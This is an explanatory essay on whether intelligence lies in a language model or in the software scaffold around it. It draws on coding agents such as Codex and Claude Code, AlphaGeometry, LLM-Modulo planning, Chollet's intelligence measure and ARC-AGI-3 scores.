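# Whether intelligence belongs to the scaffolded system or to the underlying model

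## What a scaffolded system is and what is in dispute

A scaffolded system is a language model together with the software that runs it. The software assembles the text the model receives, carries out the actions specified in the model's output, keeps records, and calls the model again until the task is over. Coding assistants and most other products sold as AI agents work this way. They do things the same model does not do in a single reply to a prompt, such as finding and fixing a bug in a large program. Developers, researchers and philosophers disagree about whether the intelligence these systems display belongs to the whole system or to the model inside it.

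The disagreement is a live one. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026, OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on a test made of unfamiliar puzzle games with one set of surrounding software and 99.9% with another. Within days the argument over that gap had reached the news, in pieces such as TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. ("AGI" is artificial general intelligence, and "harness" is another word for the surrounding software.)

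### The parts

The innermost part is the network, which consists of the weights and a fixed computation that combines them with an input. The weights are a very large collection of numbers set during training. The input is a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words turned into integers. The output is a list of probabilities, one for each token in the vocabulary, for what comes next. One run from input to output, called a forward pass, produces only this list, so the network does not write a sentence by itself.

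To write a sentence, a further procedure picks one token according to the probabilities, adds it to the end of the input, and runs the network again, repeating until a stopping point. The model is the network together with this procedure, as a developer offers it. GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude models are models in this sense. The model therefore already contains a small loop before anyone adds software around it.

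*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), an engineer's account of OpenAI's coding agent, defines the context window as the maximum number of tokens, input and output combined, that a single call to a model can use. A model can draw only on its weights and the text in the window, so yesterday's conversation affects its output only if that conversation is in the window.

The scaffold is everything that controls what goes into the model's context window and what happens to the model's output. Anthropic describes its coding product, Claude Code, as the layer around the model that provides tools and manages context, and calls such a layer an "agentic harness". In *Code as Agent Harness*, a survey of the field, Fu, Wei and colleagues (2026) give a longer list: tools, isolated environments for running code, memory, checks on the output, limits on permissions, execution loops and feedback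 channels. They write that these turn "a stateless model into a functional agent", where "stateless" means that nothing carries over from one call to the next unless it is sent again.

An older and wider term is "compound AI system". *The shift from models to compound AI systems* (Zaharia, Khattab and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a system that tackles AI tasks with several interacting components, which may include repeated calls to models, retrievers (programs that look up relevant documents) or external tools. It contrasts this with an AI model, which it describes as simply a statistical model. The term covers coding agents, but also systems in which the language model does not direct the other components. AlphaCode 2, Google's system for programming contests, uses language models to generate up to a million candidate programs for one problem, then filters and scores them. Google also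 reported that its Gemini model scored 90.04% on a broad test of knowledge. The method was to draw 32 worked answers from the model for each question and return the most common one if enough of them agreed. With a simpler prompting method, the same model scored 83.7%. Zaharia and colleagues note that people questioned how the higher score could be compared with a single call to a rival model. This was an early form of the present dispute, and the scaffold involved used no tools.

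### One bug, followed through the loop

Anthropic's documentation gives an example in which a user types "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts". The file auth.ts contains program code, and the tests are short programs that check whether the code behaves as it should.

The scaffold builds the input before the model receives anything. Bolin describes how Codex does this, and Claude Code's input has much the same parts. The input includes a list of the available tools with descriptions, general instructions, and a message setting out which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask permission. Then come any standing instructions from the user or the project, and a note of the current folder. The user's request comes last. In this case it is six words long, and the scaffold supplied most of the rest of the input.

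On the first call the model returns a request to run the command that starts the tests. It is worth being literal about this. The model runs nothing; it generates text in an agreed format that names a tool and its arguments. The scaffold reads that text, checks that the user's settings allow the command, and executes it on the user's machine. Three tests fail. The scaffold then adds both the request and the printed failures to the history. (Had the settings forbidden the command, the scaffold would have added a message of refusal instead, after which, Anthropic's documentation notes, the model typically tries another way or reports that it cannot go on.)

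The second call contains everything from the first, plus the command and its result. The model now returns requests to read two files, the faulty code and the tests, and the scaffold adds their contents to the history. On the third call, the model returns an edit to auth.ts and another request to run the tests. The scaffold changes the file and runs the three tests, which all pass. On the fourth call, the model returns a sentence reporting the fix and no tool request. The scaffold treats a reply without a tool request as the end of the work, so it stops the loop and hands control back to the user.

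The user can also stop the run in cruder ways, such as capping the number of passes or the money spent. A cap of two passes here would have ended the run before the edit, with the bug perhaps diagnosed but the file unchanged. A person can also interrupt the run, which is why Anthropic tells users that they are part of the loop too.

The repaired file is on the disk, and the history is in the scaffold. Claude Code also writes the history to a log so that the user can resume the session later. A separate memory file can hold things worth keeping, and the scaffold loads its first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes, whichever comes first, at the start of each new session. The repair does not change the network's weights, so they store nothing the system learned about auth.ts.

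Four passes fit easily into a context window. Longer jobs may not, since by Bolin's account an agent could make hundreds of tool calls before it replies to the user. The usual remedy is compaction, which replaces the older part of the history with a summary once the history passes some threshold. Summaries lose detail, and Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in a conversation may not survive. It advises users to put lasting rules in a file that Claude Code inserts again with every request. Late in a long job, what the model can take into account therefore depends on how well the earlier part was summarized.

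A scaffold does not require much software. mini-SWE-agent, a deliberately minimal scaffold for coding, runs each command independently of the last and adds each step to the list of messages for the next call. That is nearly its whole design, and its project page describes the history as completely linear.

### Where the model stops

The boundary between the model and the scaffold is clear to someone who has the weights on their own computer. It is less clear to most people who use the leading models, because they send a request to a company's server, which can do a good deal besides running the model before it returns a response.

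Some of what a scaffold stores between calls is the model's hidden reasoning. Current models write out reasoning before they reply or request a tool, and OpenAI keeps this reasoning private. In Bolin's account of Codex, the server returns the reasoning in encrypted form, Codex stores it and sends it back with the next request, and the server decrypts it for the model. A scaffold may instead discard the reasoning. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a puzzle game in which this happened, so that after every move the model had to work out the game again from a record of its moves and some brief notes. The company adds that it trains its models with their reasoning retained, and its *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* tells developers that access to earlier reasoning lets a model operate at "maximum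 intelligence". Retained reasoning can be counted as part of the scaffold, because it is a memory between calls, or as part of the model, because the developer trained the network to work with it.

Compaction in Codex has moved from the scaffold to OpenAI's server. In an early version, the user typed a command, the scaffold asked the model for a summary, and the summary came back as ordinary text. Codex now calls a compaction service on OpenAI's server, which returns a shorter history containing an encrypted item. OpenAI's documentation describes this item as opaque and not meant for people to interpret. A developer can also have the server compact the history in the middle of a response, without a separate request. Tools are similarly split, with Codex supplying the tool that runs commands on the user's machine and OpenAI's API supplying web search.

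A scaffolded system can also be a group of agents. OpenAI's *Multi-agent*, a page of developer documentation, describes a setting for the GPT-5.6 models that lets a single request, naming one model, start a tree of subagents. They all use that model, but each has its own task and context. The server gives them instructions and six actions for dealing with one another, such as creating an agent, sending it a message or waiting for it. By default three subagents can be active at once, and there is no fixed limit on how many a run creates or how deep the tree grows. One agent at the root collects their work and writes the single final answer that the caller receives. OpenAI's *Introducing the Agents API* (2026) announced that the company also hosts the Codex harness, including its compaction, tools and subagents, and that a developer can start it with a single call.

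"The model alone" can therefore mean a single forward pass, which predicts only the next token, or one stretch of text generated from one prompt, or whatever a provider's server does when a customer requests a model by name. The server may itself be running a scaffolded system. People who say that a model did something "by itself" usually mean the second of these, though the evidence they cite often comes from the third.

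Some parts of a scaffolded system don't belong solely to the model or the harness. Fu and colleagues separately categorize the code that an agent produces for its own use during a task, such as a test, a temporary tool or a reusable routine. The model writes this code, the harness executes and stores it, and it then affects what both of them do.

### Three questions

People arguing about scaffolded systems tend to treat three separate questions as one: what performs the task, what has the general ability, and what a claim or rule should name.

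Few would deny that the model and the scaffold performed the auth.ts task together. Without the loop, the model could only guess at a repair because it would never receive the test results. A much weaker model in the same loop would keep running commands without fixing the bug. Since both parts are necessary, showing that one of them is necessary doesn't settle whether the ability belongs to the model or to the whole system.

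General ability carries over to other work. The weights that repaired auth.ts can also answer a question about tax law under different software, which is evidence that the ability belongs to the model. But one scaffold can also serve many models, since Bolin mentions that Codex works with any server that follows the same interface. To find out how much of the ability comes from each part, researchers have to swap one, keep the other fixed, and measure performance.

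Whether a claim should name the model or the whole system is partly a practical choice. SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problems reported on the code-hosting site GitHub, was open to any system, and the leading entries ranged from simple loops to systems that make several attempts and review them. Its makers had mainly wanted to compare language models, so they added a leaderboard on which every model runs in the same minimal loop, mini-SWE-agent, with a command line and no other tools. They describe the results as the performance of language models, though strictly the results are for language models in that loop. Using the same loop makes the comparison fairer, but it may still suit one model better than another. OpenAI also says that evaluations rarely measure models in isolation. A regulator faces a similar choice, and could sensibly write a rule about the finished product, because the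 product acts on the world, while believing that the network is the only intelligent thing in it.

A person can answer each of these questions differently without contradiction. This resolves some of the dispute but not all of it, because "intelligence" can mean either skill at tasks or efficiency at acquiring new skills. François Chollet, who designed the ARC puzzles, defends the second meaning. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, it published a comment from Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, who separately praised the model's skill at solving novel environments and its efficiency in learning to do so.

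There are three positions on where the intelligence lies. The first holds that it belongs to the scaffolded system, because only the system carries out the tasks. The second places it in the network and regards the scaffold as equipment, or as a store of its designers' cleverness. The third holds that the answer depends on the question being asked.

Some writers would go further and drop the search for a location. von Csefalvay (2026), in *The War for the Soul of AI*, counts five places where AI researchers put intelligence (weights, composition, context, adaptation and inference) and compares the search to asking where in a hand the fist is. A fist is a way of holding the hand, and it is gone when the hand opens. He admits that this view has a weakness, since "emergence" can become a fancy word standing in for an explanation. The philosopher Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to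 Language Models*, keeps the search but adds a candidate. He argues that what a user talks to is best understood as a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation, rather than as the abstract model or the hardware running it. In the repair of auth.ts, that entity would begin with the user's request and last only as long as the thread of messages.

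## The case that the system is what is intelligent

Few people whose arguments support this position describe it in terms of intelligence. Some are engineers who noticed that the best results came from systems built around models. Others are sceptics who deny that a language model can know or plan anything on its own. The two groups disagree about how impressed to be, but their arguments complement each other.

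### Better results from the same model

In February 2024 Zaharia and colleagues gave four reasons for building compound AI systems, and the first bears most directly on ability. Suppose, they wrote, that the best language model solves 30% of coding contest problems, and that tripling its training budget would raise this to 35%. A system that draws many programs from the same model and tests each one might raise it to 80%. They cite AlphaCode as work of this kind, but the percentages are hypothetical. The example illustrates the claim that engineering sometimes improves results more than additional training does, and sooner, because a developer can change a system much faster than a training run finishes.

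The other reasons are more practical. A network's knowledge stops at its training data, so a developer who wants current information, or answers based only on files that a particular user may read, has to add retrieval. A system is also easier to control, since ordinary software can filter the model's output. And a single model has a fixed quality and cost, while customers may want cheap, instant suggestions for one job and an expensive, careful legal opinion for another. These are good reasons to build systems, but they have little to do with whether intelligence belongs to the system or the model.

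*“La gran mentira” de la IA* (2026), a column on the Argentine news site Infobae, illustrates the point about control. In 2024 OpenAI wanted a model's replies to always follow a fixed format. The model reached 93% on the company's test with training alone, and 100% only when OpenAI added a rule in code that made any other format impossible.

Zaharia and colleagues expected compound systems to remain the best route to quality even as models improved. One of them, Jared Quincy Davis, still favored such systems in July 2025. He argued in the TWIML AI podcast episode *Infrastructure Scaling and Compound AI Systems with Jared Quincy Davis* that "networks of networks" can be simultaneously faster, more accurate and cheaper than a single model.

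Even if its numbers were real, the coding example would have a weakness as an argument about intelligence, because if one of a thousand sampled programs is correct, the model wrote it and the system only picked it out. A better example would be a system whose parts do different kinds of work.

### A proof that takes two parts

AlphaGeometry, a Google DeepMind program that proves theorems in plane geometry, is such a system. *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes its two parts. The first is a symbolic engine, which applies fixed rules of geometry and algebra to the known facts, adds whatever follows, and repeats until it reaches the theorem or runs out of new facts. The engine cannot add anything to the diagram, but many olympiad problems need an extra point or line that is not in the question, and there are infinitely many to choose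 from. The second part is a language model, which proposes what to add.

To prove that a triangle with two equal sides has two equal angles, the engine first deduces everything it can from its rules, but doesn't find a proof. The language model then adds a point D at the midpoint of the third side, BC. The engine runs again with D in the diagram and finishes the proof. Harder problems need more rounds, and one from the 2015 International Mathematical Olympiad needed three extra points.

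Trinh and colleagues tested the system on 30 olympiad problems and compared it with several other arrangements of parts.

| Method | Problems solved, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone, writing proofs in ordinary language | 0 |
| Engine with geometric rules only | 7 |
| Engine with geometric and algebraic rules | 14 |
| Full engine, with constructions from GPT-4 | 15 |
| Full engine, with constructions from human-written rules of thumb | 18 |
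| AlphaGeometry: full engine, with its own language model | 25 |

Twenty-five problems is close to what an average gold medallist would solve. The engine solves 14 alone, so the language model's constructions account for the other 11. The results don't include AlphaGeometry's own language model without the engine, although it had trained on whole proofs and could have attempted the problems. The evidence that a language model fails alone comes from GPT-4, a general model from 2023, and doesn't show how current models would do. The results therefore establish that the engine can't reach 25 alone, but make it only likely that the language model can't.

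The two parts are also less separate than the table suggests. The language model learned from 100 million synthetic theorems and proofs that the engine produced. The engine ran on random diagrams, and another program traced each conclusion back to find points that the proof had used but the theorem did not mention. The language model trained on these points as examples of useful constructions, so its ability to suggest constructions came, in a sense, from the engine.

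*Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (2025) describes a successor system that still pairs a "creative" language model with a reliable engine. It has a stronger language model based on Gemini, a better engine, and a way for parallel searches to share what they find. The Decoder's *AlphaGeometry2* reports that it solves 84% of olympiad geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, up from 54% for the original.

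If intelligence means skill at a task, AlphaGeometry is more intelligent than its engine alone, and very probably more intelligent than its language model alone. But it is weak evidence for any conclusion about intelligence in Chollet's sense, which is efficiency at acquiring new skills. The original version could not take in problems about geometric inequalities because its formal language could not express them.

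### What kind of thing can know something

There is also a philosophical argument that words like "know" could apply to a system but not to a network, however good the network became. *Talking About Large Language Models* (Shanahan, 2022) distinguishes the network, which it calls the "bare-bones" model and defines as the architecture and trained parameters, from the larger system that contains it. Suppose someone enters "The first person to walk on the Moon was" and gets back "Neil Armstrong". Shanahan argues that the person has really asked which words are likely to come next in human text. One might grant that the network "knows" this. But knowing that "little" tends to follow "Twinkle, twinkle" is not knowing a fact about the world, and he thinks the same holds for the Armstrong answer.

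He argues that to have beliefs about the world, a thing must be able to tell truth from falsehood and revise its beliefs when evidence from the world contradicts them. In his view, a network models which words follow which and has nothing outside the text to check them against. He concludes that attributing beliefs to a network is a category mistake, an error about what sort of thing it is. The same claim about the whole system may still be false, but it isn't a category mistake.

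Shanahan thinks that for simple systems it is false. He imagines BOT, a question-answering program made of a language model and some software that manages the conversation, and he denies that BOT believes anything, since it has no way to check. He finds talk of belief more compelling for a system that regularly consults a source such as Wikipedia and updates itself accordingly. He also discusses SayCan, a robot in which a language model rates how useful an action would be and a separate module, using the robot's sensors, rates whether it is possible at the moment. Even there he advises caution, because nothing in the robot learned language by living among other speakers. This gives the system position less than its defenders might like: the system is the right candidate for having knowledge, but it has not yet won the post. (The argument is a cousin of the systems reply to John Searle's Chinese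 Room, which places understanding in the whole room and not in the man inside it.)

The coding agent that repaired auth.ts meets this standard better than BOT does, because the test failures came from outside the network and the agent's next edit depended on them. But the argument has a weak step. Shanahan considers whether training might produce mechanisms inside the network that deserve to be called beliefs, and he answers that no such mechanism could in itself be sensitive to truth. Yet once the scaffold has put the failures into the context window, the network's computation responds to them. It isn't clear why the channel that delivers evidence should count for more than the thing that responds to it, since a brain also depends on nerves for its evidence.

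### Where the guarantee comes from

Shanahan does not extend this argument to reasoning, since a valid inference is valid whatever it is about. His concern there is whether the model's reasoning can be trusted, and he suggests embedding the model in an algorithm that follows the rules of logic. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) developed a similar idea for planning in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*. In their field, planning means finding a sequence of actions that leads from a given situation to a goal. They hold that language models cannot make reliable plans or check them, but are very good at suggesting candidates.

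In the LLM-Modulo design, the model receives the problem and generates a candidate plan. A translation step, which often also uses a language model, converts the plan into formal notation that a set of critics can read. Some critics check correctness, such as whether each action is possible at its point in the plan and whether resources run out. Others, which can be language models, check style or the user's preferences. If all the correctness critics accept the plan, the system returns it. Otherwise, their feedback can range from a bare rejection to a list of errors or a suggested repair. A controller combines the critics' comments into a new prompt, and the model generates another plan.

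Such a system is sound if every plan it returns is correct, and this soundness comes from the critics. It is complete if it finds a correct plan whenever one exists, which depends on whether the model eventually proposes one. A poor model makes the system fail more often, but never makes it return a plan that the critics' description of the problem rules out.

The results of Kambhampati and colleagues fit this account. In Blocks World, a standard test about stacking blocks, GPT-4 alone produced correct plans for about a third of the problems. With the established plan checker VAL as the critic, success rose to 82% within 15 rounds. Repeated criticism helped only when the critic was accurate. When GPT-4 criticized its own answers to problems similar to map colouring, it did worse than with no criticism, because it failed to recognize correct answers and replaced them with wrong ones.

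But a perfect critic is not enough either. The team also tested a version of Blocks World that disguised the names of the actions and objects. The disguise makes no difference to a conventional planning program, and VAL could check these plans just as well. Success reached only about 10%, because the model rarely produced a valid plan.

Models have improved greatly since GPT-4, so these scores are not a limit on what a network can do. The point about guarantees doesn't depend on them. If a system is to guarantee correct plans, some part of it has to check them, because a model that is usually right can still be wrong. It is less clear that providing a guarantee is a form of intelligence. VAL can check a plan but cannot write one, and it relies on a formal description of the problem that people had to supply, perhaps with a language model's help. The argument supports the claim that it is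 the whole system that plans reliably, which is narrower than the claim that it is the whole system that thinks.

### The same facts as evidence against deep learning

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, has argued for some thirty years that AI needs both neural networks and symbolic programs, which operate on explicit rules and variables. In *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus (2025) reasons that networks learn well but generalize badly, and that symbolic programs do the reverse. Companies that had bet on ever larger networks now let their models run Python code, and a Python interpreter is a symbolic program. Marcus therefore credits hybrid, or "neurosymbolic", AI when a model with tools succeeds. He quotes Chollet, who agrees that a language model with a code interpreter counts as neurosymbolic.

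Marcus's main example was xAI's model Grok 4. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of academic knowledge and reasoning, Scientific American reported scores of 25.4% for the model on its own and 38.6% with tools. The tools could include web search as well as code, so some of the gain may have come from looking things up, which is not what Marcus means by symbolic reasoning.

In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published the code of Claude Code, which is more than 500,000 lines long. Marcus called the product the most neurosymbolic thing he had ever seen, and said it was "categorically" not a victory for pure language models. In a post that May, Marcus (2026) described the AI laboratories' use of harnesses as "absolute vindication". By November, according to a column in Infobae, he was accusing the companies of concealing the change. That charge is hard to sustain, as the column points out, because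 OpenAI and Anthropic have both published articles about their harnesses, although they call the work software engineering.

Half a million lines of code is also a poor measure of where the thinking happens. Infobae reports that Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, said in July 2026 that his team deletes instructions and code with every new model. He said that nearly everything left, apart from the visual interface, is security, permissions and automatic checks. These rules are symbolic, but they do not supply the abstraction and inference that Marcus thinks networks lack. If any ordinary program counts as symbolic AI, then so does the procedure that picks each token, and no language model has ever been purely a neural network.

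In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus reports better evidence from a controlled robotics comparison in a 2026 paper by Duggan and colleagues at Tufts University. The systems had to solve the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a stack is moved one piece at a time. With three blocks, a network combined with a symbolic planner succeeded 95% of the time, against 34% for the best model without one. On a four-block version that was new to it, the hybrid succeeded 78% of the time, while the models without a planner failed completely. Marcus admits that this hybrid suits only the task its makers had in mind. He calls the neurosymbolic approach a starting point and says Claude Code is obviously not AGI.

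Enthusiasts for compound systems and critics of deep learning thus agree that the network would not have done these things alone. From this, Zaharia and colleagues conclude that developers should put more effort into systems, and Marcus that the industry has overrated networks. Another high score by a scaffolded system cannot settle their disagreement, because both expect it.

### Necessary parts and contributing parts

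A defender of the network could argue that it needs tools and checkers to succeed and still have the ability itself. A computer needs electricity to find a geometry proof, but nobody attributes that ability to the power station. The history of ARC-AGI-3 fits this view. According to Infobae, the best score with the same minimal harness rose from 0.5% when the test appeared in March 2026 to 81.2% by November. Because the harness stayed the same, the improvement must have come from the models.

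The reply is that an engine and a power supply are necessary in different ways. Once a computer has enough electricity, more of it will not improve the proofs. A better deduction engine will. When Trinh and colleagues added algebraic rules to theirs, the number of problems it solved alone doubled from 7 to 14. With that engine fixed, replacing GPT-4's constructions with those of a specially trained language model raised the total from 15 to 25. The result depends on how good each part is, and the parts do different jobs, so the ability to prove theorems isn't sitting in one of them waiting for the other to switch it on. (Marvin Minsky thought that human minds, too, were made of parts that are not intelligent by themselves.)

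Some combinations are much looser. In their self-published 2026 paper *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger report that pooling a purely symbolic puzzle solver with a neural one beat either alone. But if two solvers work separately and pool their answers, each can be credited with the puzzles it solved.

The reply seems right for AlphaGeometry but is less convincing for a coding agent. The loop that repaired auth.ts contains no theory of programming and would run unchanged on a different job. The tests that separated good edits from bad ones belonged to the user's project, not the scaffold. If Cherny's description of Claude Code is accurate, much of its scaffold supports the model's work more than it helps solve the problem. But Infobae's columnist, who builds such systems for companies, gives scaffolds part of the credit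 for progress on three familiar failures: declaring a job finished without checking it, forgetting the middle of a long task, and giving up after a tool error. This is a practitioner's judgement, not an experimental result. Still, we count checking one's work and remembering what one was doing as part of a person's competence, and here some of both happens outside the network.

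## The case that intelligence must be in the network

Someone who places intelligence in the network can accept that a scaffold does some of the checking and remembering but deny that this makes the scaffold intelligent. A programmer worked out what needed checking, and the software follows those instructions. The fullest version of this argument predates coding agents and concerns AI in general, but it applies to scaffolds with little adjustment.

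### Skill and where it came from

Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) begins with two old views of the goal of AI research. In 1968, Marvin Minsky described the goal as making machines do things that would require intelligence if people did them. John McCarthy, as a later writer paraphrased him, thought machines should do tasks they have never seen and that nobody has prepared them for. Chollet prefers McCarthy's view because Minsky's requires only skill, and a developer can give a machine skill without giving it intelligence.

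His main example is chess. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have used some general ability to learn it, and could use the same ability to learn many other things. But a machine that plays chess well need not have such an ability. After IBM's program Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, researchers realized that neither the program nor what they had learned from building it carried over to anything except similar board games.

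Chollet thinks people confuse the process of intelligence with the artifact it produces. Suppose an engineer works out how to solve an IQ test question and writes the solution as a program. The program will answer correctly, but the engineer did the thinking. Chollet calls such a program "no more intelligent than the ink and paper" on which someone writes a proof. In the 1960s, a program called ANALOGY solved geometric puzzles from intelligence tests in much this way. AI researchers often complain that whenever a machine does something impressive, critics decide that the task didn't require intelligence. Chollet thinks the critics have a point, because the intelligence was the researchers' own.

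Chollet separates two kinds of generalization to avoid crediting a system with its developer's work. System-centric generalization is the ability to handle situations new to the system, while developer-aware generalization is the ability to handle situations new to both the system and its developer. A programmer might play all six levels of a game, then build an agent that practises on only two. If the agent beats the other four, it has generalized in the system-centric sense but not in the developer-aware sense, because the programmer may have built in what they learned from those levels. Chollet adds that the two notions coincide if the developer counts as part of the system. Crediting a scaffolded system with all the cleverness in its scaffold comes close to counting the developer as part of it.

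### A rule that raises the score

Chollet's formal definition turns this idea into a ratio. Leaving out some bookkeeping, a system's intelligence on one task is

(skill × generalization difficulty) ÷ (priors + experience)

and its intelligence overall is the average across a chosen range of tasks, with more weight on the tasks that people value. If two systems start with the same knowledge and get the same practice, the one that ends up more skilled is the more intelligent.

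Every term in the ratio except skill is defined relative to the shortest program that would do the task well enough. Priors are the share of that program that the system's starting state supplies. Experience is the share that practice supplies, counting only information that is relevant and new to the system. Generalization difficulty, in its developer-aware form, is the share still missing after combining the system's starting state with the shortest program that would have performed perfectly during practice.

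In the early levels of an invented game, the player pushes a block to an exit. In the later levels, the exit opens only if the block matches the colour of the frame around the screen. Suppose the shortest program that plays the whole game well is 100 lines long. A model in a plain loop starts with the equivalent of 40 of those lines, such as how to move and how to get round walls. It learns another 30 from the early levels. It has to work out the last 30, which deal with colours, when it reaches the later levels, and it succeeds in four attempts out of ten.

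The programmer now plays the game, notices the colour rule, and gives the scaffold an instruction to match the block to the frame, along with code that compares colours and plans a route. Together these account for 50 lines. Practice supplies 8 of the remaining 10, so the model has to work out only 2, and it succeeds every time.

| | Plain loop | Loop with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate (skill) | 0.40 | 1.00 |
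| Generalization difficulty | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| Priors | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| Experience | 0.30 | 0.08 |
| Intelligence on this task | 0.17 | 0.02 |

The success rate has more than doubled, but the measured intelligence has fallen by almost nine-tenths. The colour rule lowers the measured intelligence in two ways, by raising the priors in the denominator and reducing the difficulty in the numerator. The network is the same in both columns, so it hasn't become less intelligent. The game is no longer much of a test, because the programmer did the hard part of working out how something unfamiliar worked. The programmer could do that again with a different game, but the colour rule would be useless there.

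Nobody could compute these figures for a real task. *On a measure of intelligence* (Gurevich, 2024) points out that no program can calculate, or even approximate, the length of the shortest program for an arbitrary task. The fractions also depend on the programming language. A generalization difficulty of 1/100 in one language becomes almost 1 in another where every program is a million units longer. Gurevich thinks the approach can survive these problems, with the mathematics serving as inspiration. He is more doubtful that intelligence, in its broad ordinary sense, reduces to efficiency at acquiring skills. The computer scientist Leslie Valiant, whom he consulted, asked what real-world phenomenon Chollet's model was supposed to describe. A reader who calls AlphaGeometry intelligent because it proves theorems can reject Chollet's definition, and with it the argument that depends on it.

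### What training puts into the weights

The definition alone gives no reason to look for intelligence in the network. Instead of writing the rule, the programmer could generate thousands of games with matching colours and train the network on them until it applies the rule unprompted. The network would then start with the same 50 lines that the scaffold had. By Chollet's accounting, priors would again be 0.9 and the result 0.02. A person would still have noticed the rule and chosen training games to convey it.

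Chollet says developers can give a system skill through data as well as through hand-written rules. He imagines a program that only stores situations with the right action for each, and responds to a new situation by looking up the most similar one. With unlimited examples, it could master any video game, but it would never get better at handling situations unlike those examples. His real-world example is OpenAI Five, which beat top human players of the video game Dota 2 after 45,000 years' worth of play. Once the public could play against it, people who were not champions found ways to beat it reliably within days.

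Language models may have gained skill in this way too. The ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think working on the older ARC puzzles, which represent coloured grids as numbers. The prompt did not name the test or specify which colour each number stood for, yet the model used the correct colours in its reasoning. The foundation infers that the model's training data included a good deal of ARC data. It also believes that leading models had been trained, deliberately or not, on enormous numbers of similar puzzles. It regards training a model on games similar to those in its newer test as the same kind of overfitting as writing game-specific strategies into a harness, and it tries to keep both from affecting its official scores.

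Human intelligence also enters a model through the design of rewards. Training a model to reason requires an exact check of its answers, and somebody has to build that check for each new field. The foundation wrote in April 2026 that reasoning models were still "bottlenecked by human intelligence" for this reason. Scores on the foundation's test have risen steeply since, so that judgement may be out of date, but it shows how much human work the weights can contain.

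A defender of the network can reply that breadth makes the difference. The colour rule works for one game, whereas the weights can be used for a vast range of tasks, including combinations no developer had in mind. This seems to me true of most scaffolds and most networks, but the argument is about how general a part is, so it would also favour a very general piece of scaffold over a network trained for one game.

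Chollet's formalism raises another problem for the view that intelligence is in the network. It distinguishes an intelligent system from the "skill programs" that the system generates. In one of his examples, the intelligent system is a training algorithm and the skill program is the finished game-playing network. Read literally, this puts the intelligence in the training process and makes a network with fixed weights its product. Current models can avoid this problem because they adapt while they run. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper credits reasoning at test time with the first signs of real adaptability in language models, starting with OpenAI's o1 and o3. But what a model learns during a run stays in its context window, and on a long job the scaffold determines how much of it is kept. The thing that acquires a new skill therefore looks more like a network with a record of its work than a network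 alone. Chollet says his definition of intelligence includes memory.

### Memory as a "capability contortion"

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, are much less willing to count such a record as memory. They define AGI as an AI that at least equals a well-educated adult in the range of its mental abilities and its skill in each. They test for this using ten abilities from a leading theory of human intelligence, each worth 10% of the total score. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 57%. Both scored 0% out of a possible 10% for long-term memory storage, which means keeping new information from recent experience.

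In one of the storage tests, the AI reads a new 3,000-word story and answers questions about the plot after 48 hours' worth of other experiences. In another, a user asks for the Oxford comma, and the tester checks whether the AI still uses it unprompted after a week's worth of experiences. The later part of every test takes place in a new session with external tools switched off, so the AI can't find the material in its context window or look it up. A model whose weights stay fixed between sessions has nowhere else to store it.

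People who use these models every day may not notice the gap, because software keeps putting the old material back. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a capability contortion, meaning that strength in one ability covers for weakness in another. Their leading example is the use of very long context windows, sometimes holding an entire codebase, in place of long-term storage. They object that this is expensive, can overload the model's attention, and breaks down on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. Retrieval is their other example. They argue that it hides two weaknesses: the model cannot reliably get at what its weights contain, and it has no lasting, updatable record of its own experience. (Gary Marcus, who credits hybrid systems with the industry's recent successes, is a co-author. He can hold both views, since each implies that networks alone lack something important.)

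In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) finds the scoring too lenient because a system that retains nothing between sessions loses only ten points. He doubts that such a system could be generally intelligent, and says that current models use context windows and retrieval to "fake persistence". Hendrycks and colleagues partly anticipate this objection, warning that an AI that scored 90% in total but had no long-term storage would have a form of amnesia. The scores are a year old, and OpenAI has released several models since GPT-5.

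People who agree about the gap can still disagree about what should fill it. *AI-native Memory* (2024) also rejects the idea that ever longer context windows will lead to AGI, but it concludes that AGI should be a system, with the language model as processor, the context as working memory and a separate store as the disk. By this analogy, the separate store is a normal part of the system rather than a way to hide the model's inability to remember.

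A scaffold that saves notes and loads them again later contains no information about any particular task. Under Chollet's accounting, adding it to the loop in the invented game would leave the priors at 0.4, because it holds nothing about blocks or colours until the model writes something down. The objection that defeats the colour rule therefore doesn't apply to a general-purpose memory.

Nobody tests people with their short-term memory removed, which is a good reply to a test that discards the model's reasoning after every move, as in the puzzle game that OpenAI complained about. It is a weaker reply to Hendrycks and colleagues, who test working memory separately and gave GPT-5 full marks for the part that uses text. They remove outside help, not short-term memory, and people also take memory tests without their notebooks.

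Whether a scaffold's memory is more like a notebook or more like part of a mind may depend on how well it works. In another of the tests, a user says that he now weighs 160 pounds, not 155, and a week's worth of experiences later asks for a calculation that depends on his weight. A file containing both figures helps only if something works out which is current. If a scaffolded system handled such updates as dependably as a person does, it would be hard to say what it lacked, other than memory inside the model itself. Hendrycks and colleagues say that retrieval is no substitute for integrated memory, but they also suggest that real long-term memory might be an added module that keeps adjusting the weights, so they don't object to additions as such.

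### The Bitter Lesson applied to scaffolds

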